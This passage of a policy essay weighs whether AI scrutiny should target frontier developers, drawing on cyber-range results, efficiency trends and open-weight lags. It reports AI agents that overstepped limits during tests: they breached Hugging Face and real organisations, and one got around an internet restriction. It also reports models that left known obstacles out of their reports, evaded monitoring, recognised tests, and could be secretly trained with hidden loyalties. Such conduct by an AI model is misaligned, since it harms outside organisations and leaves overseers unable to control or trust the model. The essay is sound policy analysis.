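| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
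| Best American models by July 2026 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

With only ten attempts, a model that finishes three could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and one that finishes only one could have a rate of up to 45 percent. So the finished attempts alone don't show whether Kimi K3 is better or worse than the first version of Mythos Preview. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes partial progress, and by that measure Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. It was also behind in a test on 41 flaws in browser software, where the best models managed to run their own code on the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 never did.

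AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding a twelfth run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

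Neither simulation had human defenders, and AISI switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions of the closed models. A configuration error also gave the models more access to Zero Energy's internal systems than AISI had intended. The results still show a large difference between models under similar conditions, which is enough to support the premise, but given these conditions they don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company from outside. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the most capable models in its cyber tests have always been closed.

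However, the most capable model doesn't always come from the largest training run. The later version of Mythos Preview finished twice as many attempts as the first, although Anthropic had not announced a new model in between. The premise is also weaker outside cybersecurity, because a dangerous biological capability could appear first in a small, specialised model.

### Thresholds that developers say they have reached

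Frontier developers also publish their own judgements of how dangerous their models are. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of capability, including High and the more serious Critical. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. In August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, and in September it confirmed that the model had reached that level. In November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and risks of two new models. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the card's main conclusions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that is also High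 in AI self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI systems.

OpenAI chose the levels and judged its own models against them, so these declarations are weaker evidence than AISI's tests. But the declarations also had a downside for the company. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its restrictions so much that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Irregular, an outside firm, partly supports the declaration for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

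GPT-6.2 Sol is the harder case for rules based on training runs. It is lighter than GPT-6.2 Astra and costs customers a quarter as much, yet it succeeded in 50.5 percent of attempts in OpenAI's test on recent browser flaws, against 53.5 percent for Astra. Ball and Ramakrishnan had made a similar point about o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly too small to meet California's proposed threshold. Both examples suggest that dangerous capabilities appear first at frontier *developers*, and that a developer's largest model may not be the only one worth testing.

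The declarations also can't establish that other companies' models are safer, because a developer that doesn't test for a capability won't report finding it.

### Few, visible and able to pay

Few people dispute that only a small number of developers train frontier models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) worried that rules applying only to these developers could make the market for frontier models more concentrated, and proposed countering this with public subsidies for smaller developers and antitrust action.

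It is less clear that governments can see what happens in frontier training. A government can easily identify OpenAI and find out roughly how many chips it has, but it has much more trouble finding out what the company's newest model can do. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments know mostly what the companies have chosen to tell them. Researchers outside the frontier companies can't reproduce the largest models or their training. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) likewise found "systemic opacity in key areas" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

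Hadfield proposes a national register. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how large their most advanced models are, what data they used, which tests they ran and what they know about the risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was on the register, much as employers check that an applicant may legally work. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that others had not looked for, the government could suspend the registration of similar models. She would set the threshold just beyond the largest existing model because the government's knowledge ends there, without claiming that models become dangerous at that size. This answers the objection that nobody has found the number of operations at which training becomes dangerous, at least for a rule that only requires information.

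Testing costs very little for companies of this size. The median successful run on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a dozen runs came to about $2,000. The larger expense was the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the network. But the low cost of each run weakens the case for testing *only* the frontier. AISI estimated that a full attempt on The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Once a test exists, an institute can afford to run it on every serious open-weight release too, though not on every derivative.

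### Agents that reached outside systems

The third premise is about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and can use tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers run many agents during training and testing, and developers' staff use them for programming and research, often before the public has access. In 2026, agents repeatedly reached computers that their developers had not meant them to reach.

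The best-known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably done it, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

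METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that around 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them. That motive is less alarming than a plan to escape, but the effect on Hugging Face was much the same.

Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of these tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic then stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It disclosed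 a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI itself detected a further case, in which an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI stopped the run, and within five days it had reported the incident and paused the training and tool use of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training had only recently resumed by mid-November, after OpenAI cut the models off from the internet. OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within the limits of its instructions.

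Such accidents also happen outside the developers. AISI, a government laboratory, discovered one of its own after a routine exercise with seven models and 122 runs, in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It has since changed the test environment, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack on other people's software. The premise therefore needs a small correction, because the danger is greatest wherever people give the most capable systems tools and long tasks. For now, this happens mostly inside the companies that train them.

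### More dangerous, or more closely watched

Frontier companies account for most recorded incidents, but that could be misleading. An incident is recorded only if an agent misbehaves, somebody notices and somebody tells the public. A company that monitors its agents well and reports incidents honestly can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

The Hugging Face case is partial evidence against this explanation, because Hugging Face's own staff were the first to notice the intrusion. They might well have noticed an intrusion by a small laboratory's agents too. But they might never have learned whose agents were responsible, and the laboratory might not have searched its own records.

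A better comparison keeps the level of monitoring constant. AISI ran OpenAI models through the same kind of simulation, where it could observe every run, and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports rates of 29.2 percent of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Closer monitoring can't explain that difference. However, both models come from OpenAI, and its safety filters for cyberattacks were switched off, so the result doesn't show how a trailing developer's agents would compare in ordinary use.

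Scale is probably also part of the explanation. Few small laboratories can afford to run 1,200 agents in a single test. Even if frontier agents were no riskier per hour of work than other agents, the frontier companies would have more incidents because their agents work many more hours. An inspector who wants to prevent as many accidents as possible should still start with those companies. But the record doesn't show that smaller developers are more careful. If their monitoring is weaker, they may have had incidents they don't know about.

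### Concentrated power

The fourth premise is that the companies and governments that control frontier AI might deliberately misuse it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Throughout history, anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running. Their ability to refuse has been an important protection. If AI systems could do this work, a small group or even one person could seize a state without their help.

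They describe several ways this might happen. A head of state could insist on military and administrative systems that obey him personally. The head of an AI company, or a few employees, could secretly train a model to serve their interests, then sell it to the army and the civil service, where its loyalty might stay hidden until it mattered. If such a model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could keep the best models to themselves and use thousands of copies to plan, persuade and hack while everyone else had much weaker ones.

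Davidson and his co-authors want developers to forbid their models from helping with a coup, to let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and to share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions. A smaller actor can hardly plant a hidden loyalty in a model that is widely used in government, and by definition it doesn't have exclusive access to the most capable model. Inspecting small developers would therefore be of little use against hidden loyalties or exclusive access.

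However, the argument doesn't support the word "only". A ruler can seize power at home without the best model in the world, because he just has to be stronger than his domestic opponents. Even a state with little compute could fine-tune an open-weight model for surveillance and command, and use it to replace officials who might refuse an order. The openly loyal army is therefore a fixed-capability problem.

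A second objection is that closer supervision of frontier companies gives a government more influence over them, and heads of state are among the people Davidson and his co-authors worry about. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly one department could switch off a leading model without a hearing. A president with that power could use it against companies that refused to serve him. This is a good reason to divide the supervision among agencies, courts, legislators and outside auditors, but not to leave the companies unsupervised, because nobody would discover a hidden loyalty without looking inside.

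### The frontier as an early warning

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Kimi K3, which also finished it, came out a hundred days later, on 16 July. Moonshot AI then published the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anyone who read AISI's results in April had about three months to prepare for strangers being able to run such a model without supervision.

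This is the most practical of the five premises, because it makes the frontier useful even to people who care mainly about smaller actors. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, and put it at four to seven months in mid-2026. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy results.

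The warning has to arrive in time, and AISI's experience suggests it may not. AISI spent five months preparing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress caught the institute off guard. If testers wait until they suspect a new capability before spending five months building a test for it, the open-weight version may be available by the time they finish. AISI would have to build its tests well ahead of the models, which is difficult when nobody knows which capability comes next.

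Tests before release can also miss abilities that users discover later. Anderljung and Korinek give the example of GPT-3, which researchers had used widely for nine months before anyone found that it solved problems much better when told to think step by step.

Early warning requires information about frontier models, but it doesn't require delaying or forbidding them. So the fifth premise supports tests, reports and inspectors with access to unreleased models. To justify licences or pauses, supporters need to appeal to loss of control, concentrated power, or misuse so severe that defenders could not prepare for it in a few months.

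### Companies that already publish the most

One objection is that more scrutiny at the frontier would add little, because the leading developers already publish more about safety than anyone else, and an examiner with limited time might learn more at a company that publishes nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on deception, unintended communication between agents and how well humans can monitor the model's reasoning, with contributions from AISI and the research group Apollo Research. In the card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI makes several embarrassing admissions, including that both models it covers were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring in some tests.

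ARI (2026), an American policy group, and 19 other organisations replied to this kind of argument in an open letter to the Senate. They wrote that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies choose to disclose, and that the companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. The record partly supports this. OpenAI published its worry about the Critical level within a day of reaching that conclusion, but the public waited months to hear about Anthropic's earliest breaches.

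Developers' admissions are also a reason to give inspectors more access. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than at other times, so published scores become less reliable as models become more capable. Reading the scores more carefully won't fix this, so an inspector would need to see how the model behaves in real work inside the company.

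The objection is therefore fairly strong against more paperwork at the frontier. Another published plan from OpenAI probably matters less than a first one from a company that has never written any. The objection is much weaker against independent inspection, which can reveal things a company has overlooked or decided not to publish.

### Models that never leave the company

Another objection is that rules about training runs and releases miss the period in between, when a company uses a model internally. For example, OpenAI built and tested GPT-6.1 Astra but never released it, so a rule requiring a report only at release would never have applied.

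Internal use can be riskier than public use in some respects. Employees may work with a model that has fewer safeguards, give it access to the company's code and computers, and use it to design its successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a model above the compute threshold discovers a much more efficient method, and the company uses that method to train a better model below the threshold. Applying a rule to each training run separately does not handle this case well.

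Before OpenAI extended the internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it evaluated the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built a central system, called Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. No outsider has to approve these precautions. ARI and its co-signatories want more examination before both internal and external deployment, and want independent audits to be mandatory.

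This objection concerns the duties placed on companies and doesn't affect the choice of which companies to regulate. It is hard in practice to decide when internal use begins, because developers save many versions of a model during training and may try out any of them. Examining every version before use would hold up work every few days, but examining only the finished model might miss months of use. Regular access for inspectors, together with a duty to report before a model gets wider permissions, seems more workable than a single test at a fixed moment.

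### A slower leader and a less careful rival

The most serious objection is that a rule might slow a careful leader and let a less careful rival overtake it. Everyone would then depend on the rival's weaker precautions, so the rule would have made the frontier more dangerous.

For this to happen, the delay must be longer than the leader's advantage, the rule must not bind the rival, and the rival must be worse in some way that matters. The last condition is plausible. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks, and its developer then published the weights.

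How long a rule delays a release depends on what it requires. A report that a company writes during testing adds almost no delay. A review that must finish before release can add much more, especially if it applies to every new model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A 60-day review of each model would take up most of that interval, and three such delays in a row would add up to six months, about the whole lead over open-weight models that AISI measured. The company could shorten the delay by submitting early versions during training, but it would then have to convince the reviewers that the final version was no more dangerous.

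The rule's effect depends just as much on which rivals it binds. OpenAI's closest competitors are other American companies, and a federal law would slow all of them together. A foreign rival could still overtake them, but one that depends on distilling American models or copying published methods would itself slow somewhat when the leaders did. It could catch up this way more easily than it could get ahead. Chip controls also make it harder for a Chinese company to use an American pause to train a larger model, although they did not prevent Kimi K3.

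In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and dropped a planned release. In November it introduced a model that, by its own account, outperformed Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a benchmark of professional work. OpenAI thus remained at the frontier after a pause of under two months. This one case provides little evidence about the effects of a year-long pause, or of one that a government imposed on unwilling companies.

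The objection is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse. If the leader's own system is the most likely to cause an accident, racing to stay ahead of a less careful rival can make an accident happen sooner. A government would have to compare the two risks, which requires knowing how well each company controls its agents. It could require American companies by law to provide this information, but for a foreign rival it would have to rely on published models, intelligence or an agreement with the rival's government.

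## How quickly capabilities reach smaller actors

Scrutiny of the frontier helps most if smaller actors need a while to catch up. How long they need depends largely on cost, and the cost of matching an old result falls quickly. Training a program to classify ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) start from examples like these in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and build a simple model of who benefits.

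### Why access spreads while the leaders stay ahead

In the model, a developer spends i dollars on training. The money buys a number of operations, and the operations produce a level of performance p:

p = f(h(i))

Here h converts dollars into operations and f converts operations into performance. Better chips improve h, and better training methods improve f. Both improvements make any given level of performance cheaper, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Each actor also gets more performance from the same budget, which they call the performance effect.

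In their illustration, a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some "Capability X". After one round of improvements, the large investor can train one. After another, the company can too, and eventually so can the individual. Meanwhile, the same improvements have taken the large investor well past Capability X, so it is also likely to be the first to find the next dangerous capability.

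The leaders lose this advantage only where extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on the task now brings almost no benefit.

The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, which understates the lead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year and everyone has the same methods, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about ten months behind, and would stay that far behind if it also increased its compute fivefold a year. If its compute stayed flat, it would fall about seven months further behind every year, even though it could train models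 that nobody could have trained a few years earlier.

### How fast the required compute falls

If methods improve by a factor g each year, the time until a capability needs only 1/r of the original compute is

t = log r / log g.

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column shows when it would take 10^23 FLOP, which eight H100 chips could do in about a year at the sustained speed assumed for the chip controls above.

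| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time until it costs 10^25 FLOP | Time until it costs 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

The cost in dollars falls somewhat faster because chips improve too. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, then at the slowest rate the cost falls tenfold in 1.6 years instead of 2.1.

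The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is about a 2.7-fold improvement a year, which most people round to three.

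The sixfold rate is the main result of a later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then estimates how much extra compute increases capability and attributes the remaining progress to better methods and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho also wrote, gives a range of 2- to 50-fold for the sixfold estimate, depending on which family of models is used to estimate the relationship between compute and capability.

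The two highest rates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed for each level of capability fell. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median drop across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

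These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared. MIRI's figures include gains from post-training and distillation, while the main analysis in the 2025 paper excludes models known to be distilled. Excluding them makes sense when estimating how fast the frontier could advance with a fixed amount of compute. MIRI's approach suits smaller actors better, because they can use whatever the leaders have already produced.

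The data are also thin. Each of MIRI's lines rests on at most eight models, and one line implies an implausible improvement of nearly 30,000-fold a year. The estimate can also depend heavily on the starting model. In Epoch AI's database, xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 have capability scores within three points of one another, which is less than the uncertainty in each score. Kimi K2.5 came out about half a year after the other two and used about a ninetieth of Grok 4's estimated compute but about an eleventh of GPT-5's. Epoch AI labels the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

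Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2025 paper, made a similar objection in the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He suspected that the result depended on a few models trained with wastefully large amounts of compute. When the post's author removed two of these models, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that part of his criticism. He still considered the method unreliable, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but he agreed that threefold is too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

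Ho and MIRI differ more in their methods than in their best guesses. Ho, who calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", guesses that required compute falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. MIRI guesses 20-fold, with an interval of 2 to 200. On Ho's interval, a tenfold fall could take anywhere from seven months to more than three years. A legal threshold that looks sensible when a legislature passes it could therefore be out of date before it takes effect, or could last for several years.

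The last column of the table is the least certain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations on small models and surveyed estimates for others. Together, these innovations made training less than 100 times as efficient at small scales, whereas the 2024 paper implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs grow. The main one is the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

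If this pattern continues, large developers gain more from new methods than small ones do, and required compute falls more slowly as it approaches the amount a small actor can afford. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above about 10^18 FLOP, so their conclusions about large models depend on a very long extrapolation. They also left out most of the gains from better data and post-training, which may help small models most.

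### Measured lags

Another way to estimate the delay is to compare the best open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI has done this for cyberattacks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several broader comparisons.

| Source | Test | Open-weight models | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
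| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–5 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Photographs of furniture assembly | Best tested by September 2026 | About 7 months |

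The four-month figure depends heavily on how Epoch AI defines catching up. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted the open-weight model as level if that model won at least 5 percent of the comparisons. This test is lenient, and the average lag grows to six months if the open-weight model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's.

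Kimi K2.6 had a central score of 151.6 when Moonshot AI released it in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The average gap in capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an advance that took OpenAI eight and a half months.

Epoch AI also warns that its result probably understates the true lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that some of the difference may come from hosting companies that run open models badly. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Epoch AI can't include a model in its index without enough public scores.

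In the short cyber tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts at problems in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it is poor at long tasks. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

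AISI also notes that it didn't try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so determined users might do a little better. Its results came too early to show whether open-weight developers would match the large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Later results from Kimi K3 are mixed. It finished The Last Ones once, but on average it got only about as far as Opus 4.6, a model more than five months older.

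Most of these models need a server, but Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. Someone with a good gaming computer could then have run a model about a year behind OpenAI's, although they would have needed decades to train such a model with the compute available to them.

### Routes from the frontier to everyone else

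The difference is possible because most smaller actors download a model instead of training one. Once a company publishes a model, everyone else lags the frontier by no more than that company does. The short delays in the table therefore depend on decisions to publish by a few developers, most of them Chinese. If they all stopped publishing, newer capabilities would reach smaller actors much later, though the existing weights would remain in circulation.

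Distillation helps those developers stay close without much larger training runs of their own. Epoch AI describes an early example in which DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, a small language model from Google, with 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, so distillation saves compute only for developers who can use a model that someone else has trained.

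Distillation also has limits as a way of catching up. A student model learns most about the topics its developer asked the teacher model about, and a closed model may refuse to demonstrate a cyberattack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one reason Kimi K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than its general scores would predict.

Smaller actors can learn methods from published research even when the developer does not release the model. Leading American companies now publish less about their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think new methods now spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs and researchers who independently have the same idea. Chinese developers still publish many of their methods, which other trailing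 companies can use.

Theft of the weights would eliminate the lag. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The thief would have the newest model without the developer's monitoring. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A state with little compute might gain the most, because running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training an equivalent one.

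Ordinary customers can also use the newest models on the day of release through the developer's website or API. The price of a given level of performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, according to research cited in the MIRI post. A criminal with a stolen credit card can therefore get near-frontier capabilities without an open-weight model, as long as the developer's filters don't stop the requests. But the developer still controls access, so it can withdraw a capability that spreads this way.

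The last route is decentralised training, in which people at many sites combine their chips over the internet. Chips in a data centre normally exchange data at every training step, and ordinary internet connections are much too slow for this. Each site instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then send one another compressed versions of the changes to their parameters, and average them.

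The start-up Prime Intellect used decentralised training in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but a seventh of DeepSeek-V3 and about a two-hundredth of 10^26. Compute grew between these two runs roughly as fast as it did for frontier runs, so there is no sign that decentralised training is catching up, though two runs are too few to establish a trend. Decentralised training is still worth watching because no single cloud provider or chip buyer would see the whole run.

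### What a lag in months leaves out

When progress is fast, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely track the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. On their 2025 trend, this length grew about 7.6-fold a year. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader could complete tasks only half as long, and a model six months behind, tasks little more than a third as long. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar example on a different scale. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model already scored 60.

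The size of this gap matters when two sides compete directly, for instance when a defender uses a leading model to find software flaws before an attacker does. It matters less when the trailing model is already good enough to do harm, because a criminal can still use it even if closed models are six months ahead. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between the makers of the Firefox browser publishing a security fix and users receiving the update. The model used the published fixes for six releases to identify the flaws and write attacks that needed only a single click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

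But a high score doesn't show that a model can cause the harm in practice. AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker may also need money, patience or an accomplice, which having the model's weights doesn't provide.

AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, and the lag could be different in biology. Someone who learns from a model how to grow a virus still has to succeed in a laboratory, which could make the delay before any harm much longer. But Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and they think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. Eight modern chips could perform that many operations in about nine hours, so if a tool that took this much computation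 to train became dangerous, small groups could train one without waiting for better methods or cheaper chips.

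## The argument for scrutinising smaller actors, and the resilience alternative

People who want authorities to watch smaller actors worry about cases such as a small group training a dangerous biological tool on a rented server, which an inspector at OpenAI or Anthropic would never see. They argue that a capability for mass harm becomes cheap soon after it first appears. Of the many people who can then afford it, a few will want to use it and others will handle it carelessly. Nobody can reliably stop every attack, and one success might kill thousands or millions of people. They conclude that governments must keep most people from getting the capability. Toner accepts nearly all of this argument as it applies to deliberate attacks, but rejects the conclusion.

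### Bostrom's easy bombs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would have failed, because students would have guessed the secret and foreign scientists would have rediscovered it. Confiscating the materials would have failed too, since glass and metal are everywhere. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and he considers this luck.

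Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make it extremely likely that civilisation is devastated, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime, they cannot reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

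He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group that no punishment could deter. Suppose 100 million people can use a dangerous model, one in a million tries to cause a catastrophe with it, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99 percent.

Restricting the model to a million people would leave one attempt, with a 5 percent chance of success. Leaving access unchanged but making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed would reduce the chance of at least one success to 39 percent. These inputs are invented, and the calculation overstates the benefit of restriction by assuming that would-be attackers lose access as often as everyone else, when they would probably try harder to keep it. But it shows why even a small share of malicious users is alarming when access is wide, and why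 defences have to be very good to compensate.

For technologies as easy to build as the glass bomb, Bostrom thinks only extreme surveillance could work. He describes a society in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would become affordable for the whole world if it cost about $140 per person a year. He acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known.

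Milder restrictions can work if an attacker needs something scarce. Capable models become less scarce every year, but someone who wants to release a virus also needs DNA, equipment and skill.

### Three measures against malicious actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes restrictions of this milder kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

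They have separate plans for great powers and for terrorists. They expect great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one state dominance over the rest. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. Threats of this sort are no use against a terrorist group, which is less predictable and has no large data centre to lose. For terrorists and small pariah states, the plan is therefore to limit what they can do, with three sets of measures:

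- **Compute security** means knowing where advanced chips are. Sellers would need a licence that names each recipient, inspectors would check that the chips had stayed there, and the chips themselves could report their location and switch off if someone moved them to a forbidden country.
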